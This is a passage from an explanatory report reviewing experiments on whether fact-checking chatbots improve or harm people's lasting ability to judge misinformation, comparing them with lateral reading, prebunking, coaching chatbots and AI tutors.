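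The strongest evidence of a decline comes from India. When the researchers used only the last false item from the first session as the baseline, the chatbot group fell 0.53 points relative to control, which is unlikely to be chance. The groups that saw links or explanations also fell by about 0.25 points on this measure, though not significantly. Without knowing how much each group had gained on that item, we can't tell whether people forgot a correction or became worse than before. The sample is also unclear, because the paper lists 781 people in India's chatbot and control groups but reports results for about 889.

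New claims matter most for judging whether people learned a method. In India, the chatbot group declined about as much on claims the chatbot had never discussed as on claims it had. Jaidka and colleagues interpret this as possible harm to people's judgment of new claims. In Singapore, the group declined only on repeated claims. In the United States, all three correction groups scored better on repeated claims, which suggests that people simply benefited from seeing an item again.

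A separate test later in the second session used new claims. People who had originally used the chatbot did somewhat worse than the control group in India, about the same in Singapore and somewhat better in the United States, but none of these differences was significant. The chatbot doesn't seem to have taught people a method they could use a week later, but the evidence that it harmed their judgment is weak.

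Jaidka and colleagues think that people trusted the chatbot's verdict instead of practicing the steps behind it. The underlying theory, which Jaidka and Cai (2026) describe in *Why we believe chatbots*, is that people apply social habits to machines that talk like humans, so they can take politeness and fluency as signs of competence and examine an answer less carefully.

Some of the conversations fit this explanation. When the chatbot asked one American to describe the picture of the parade, the person answered, "I believe that was a good topic." The chatbot continued through its remaining steps and gave a verdict anyway. Few people replied in any detail to its final summary, and most of those who did accepted the verdict. But the experiment didn't measure whether people practiced the method, so a single conversation may not have been enough. The chatbot was also slow and repetitive at times,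 and it ran on Llama 3.1, an older model.

### Feeling better informed

Jaidka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment as further evidence that chatbots can raise confidence without improving judgment. In that experiment, which Jaidka and Furniturewala reported in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, 894 people in the United States and India learned about party policies from a list of news articles or from a chatbot that discussed them. The articles came either from Google News or from a search system built on GPT-4o.

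Chatbot users were more confident and reported learning more than people who read a list from Google News. But the drop in discernment depended heavily on where the news came from:

| What people used | Confidence | Discernment |
|---|---|---|
| List from the GPT-4o system | +0.01 | −0.15 |
| Chatbot with news from the GPT-4o system | +0.19 | −0.19 |
| Chatbot with Google News | +0.18 | −0.06 |

These are differences from the Google News list, roughly in standard deviations. Only the chatbot that used news from the GPT-4o system significantly lowered discernment. With the same source of news, switching from a list to a chatbot lowered discernment by only about 0.05. The chat format may therefore explain most of the extra confidence but little of the lost discernment. *The News with ChatGPT*, which appears to describe an earlier version of the study, reports that the GPT-4o system's articles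 were less relevant and more controversial than those from Google News.

Even the direction of the result is somewhat uncertain, because one table in the supplement labels the score "susceptibility" to misinformation and another labels it "discernment". If higher scores mean better discernment, the drop was mainly among men, but the earlier version describes a larger drop among people who were not men. Participants also didn't check rumors or take a later test, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether fact-checking with a chatbot teaches people anything.

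### How long do other lessons last?

The most direct alternative to a chatbot is teaching people to check claims themselves. Professional fact-checkers use lateral reading, leaving a page to see what other sources report about it. A popular way to teach this is SIFT (stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace the claim to its original context). *Althea* (2026) summarizes research in which such lessons improved people's evaluation of sources, though the benefits faded without reinforcement.

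Prebunking instead prepares people before they see misinformation, for example with a game that shows them common manipulation techniques. Jaidka and colleagues cite studies in which one exposure to prebunking made people more resistant to misinformation for weeks. The chatbot's effect in their own experiment didn't last as long, but the studies used different tests and participants, so this isn't a fair comparison.

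Human teaching can fail too. In India, an hour of in-person media literacy training did not measurably improve people's ability to identify misinformation. Ordinary fact-checks also vary in how long their effects last. In experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, the effects were still measurable after two weeks, but corrections of misconceptions about COVID-19 in the United States, Great Britain and Canada lost their effect within weeks.

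Neither method fully solves the problem of plausible rumors. Prebunking teaches people to spot manipulation, but the neighbor with the bakery story isn't manipulating anyone. Lateral reading is more useful because it can reveal that five websites copied the same post. But if nobody has published anything reliable, reading more pages won't settle the question, and the useful lesson is to ask the baker or wait.

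### Can a chatbot coach instead of giving a verdict?

*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that coached people in lateral reading and SIFT without answering their question. In the preregistered experiment, 261 people used a search engine to answer one medical question, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag. One group saw only search results, a second also saw an AI summary that the researchers designed to give the wrong answer, and a third saw the same kind of summary with the coach beside it.

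The coach didn't significantly improve people's answers or make them search more. Many engaged with it thoughtfully, but chatting took time away from looking at sources, and some people wanted a quicker answer. The test took only about seven minutes and didn't include a later question without the coach, so it shows that coaching may not help immediately but doesn't show whether people learn from it.

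In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tutor that asks people for evidence, questions their assumptions and challenges weak arguments. Twenty people rated it higher than ordinary chatbots. But ratings don't measure learning, and a rumor can be false without containing a logical fallacy.

Rani and colleagues found weak evidence that guiding questions help. People whose chatbot asked more of them were better at detecting new fakes afterward (a correlation of 0.29), although they did slightly worse during the conversation. But guiding questions correlated more strongly with accuracy before the conversations (0.46), so people who were already good at the task may have led the chatbot to ask more of them. The researchers also examined many conversational strategies, which makes a chance result more likely.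 In the three-country experiment, the chatbot asked everyone questions and produced no lasting gain.

Chatbots can teach other subjects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher on practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version designed to guide students largely avoided this harm. In *StudentBench* (2026), an hour with an AI tutor improved scores on new questions from a graduate admissions exam as much as an hour with a human tutor did. The students took that test right after the lesson, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

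Jaidka and colleagues suggest that a fact-checking chatbot could demonstrate its method once, then leave out more steps with each new claim and ask the user to supply them. Spacing the claims over time would give users practice remembering the method. With unverified claims, though, the chatbot can't immediately tell users whether they were right, as it could with an exam question. It could ask them to write down how likely they think the claim is to be true and what evidence would change their estimate, then return to the claim once the facts are known, but none of these experiments tried that.
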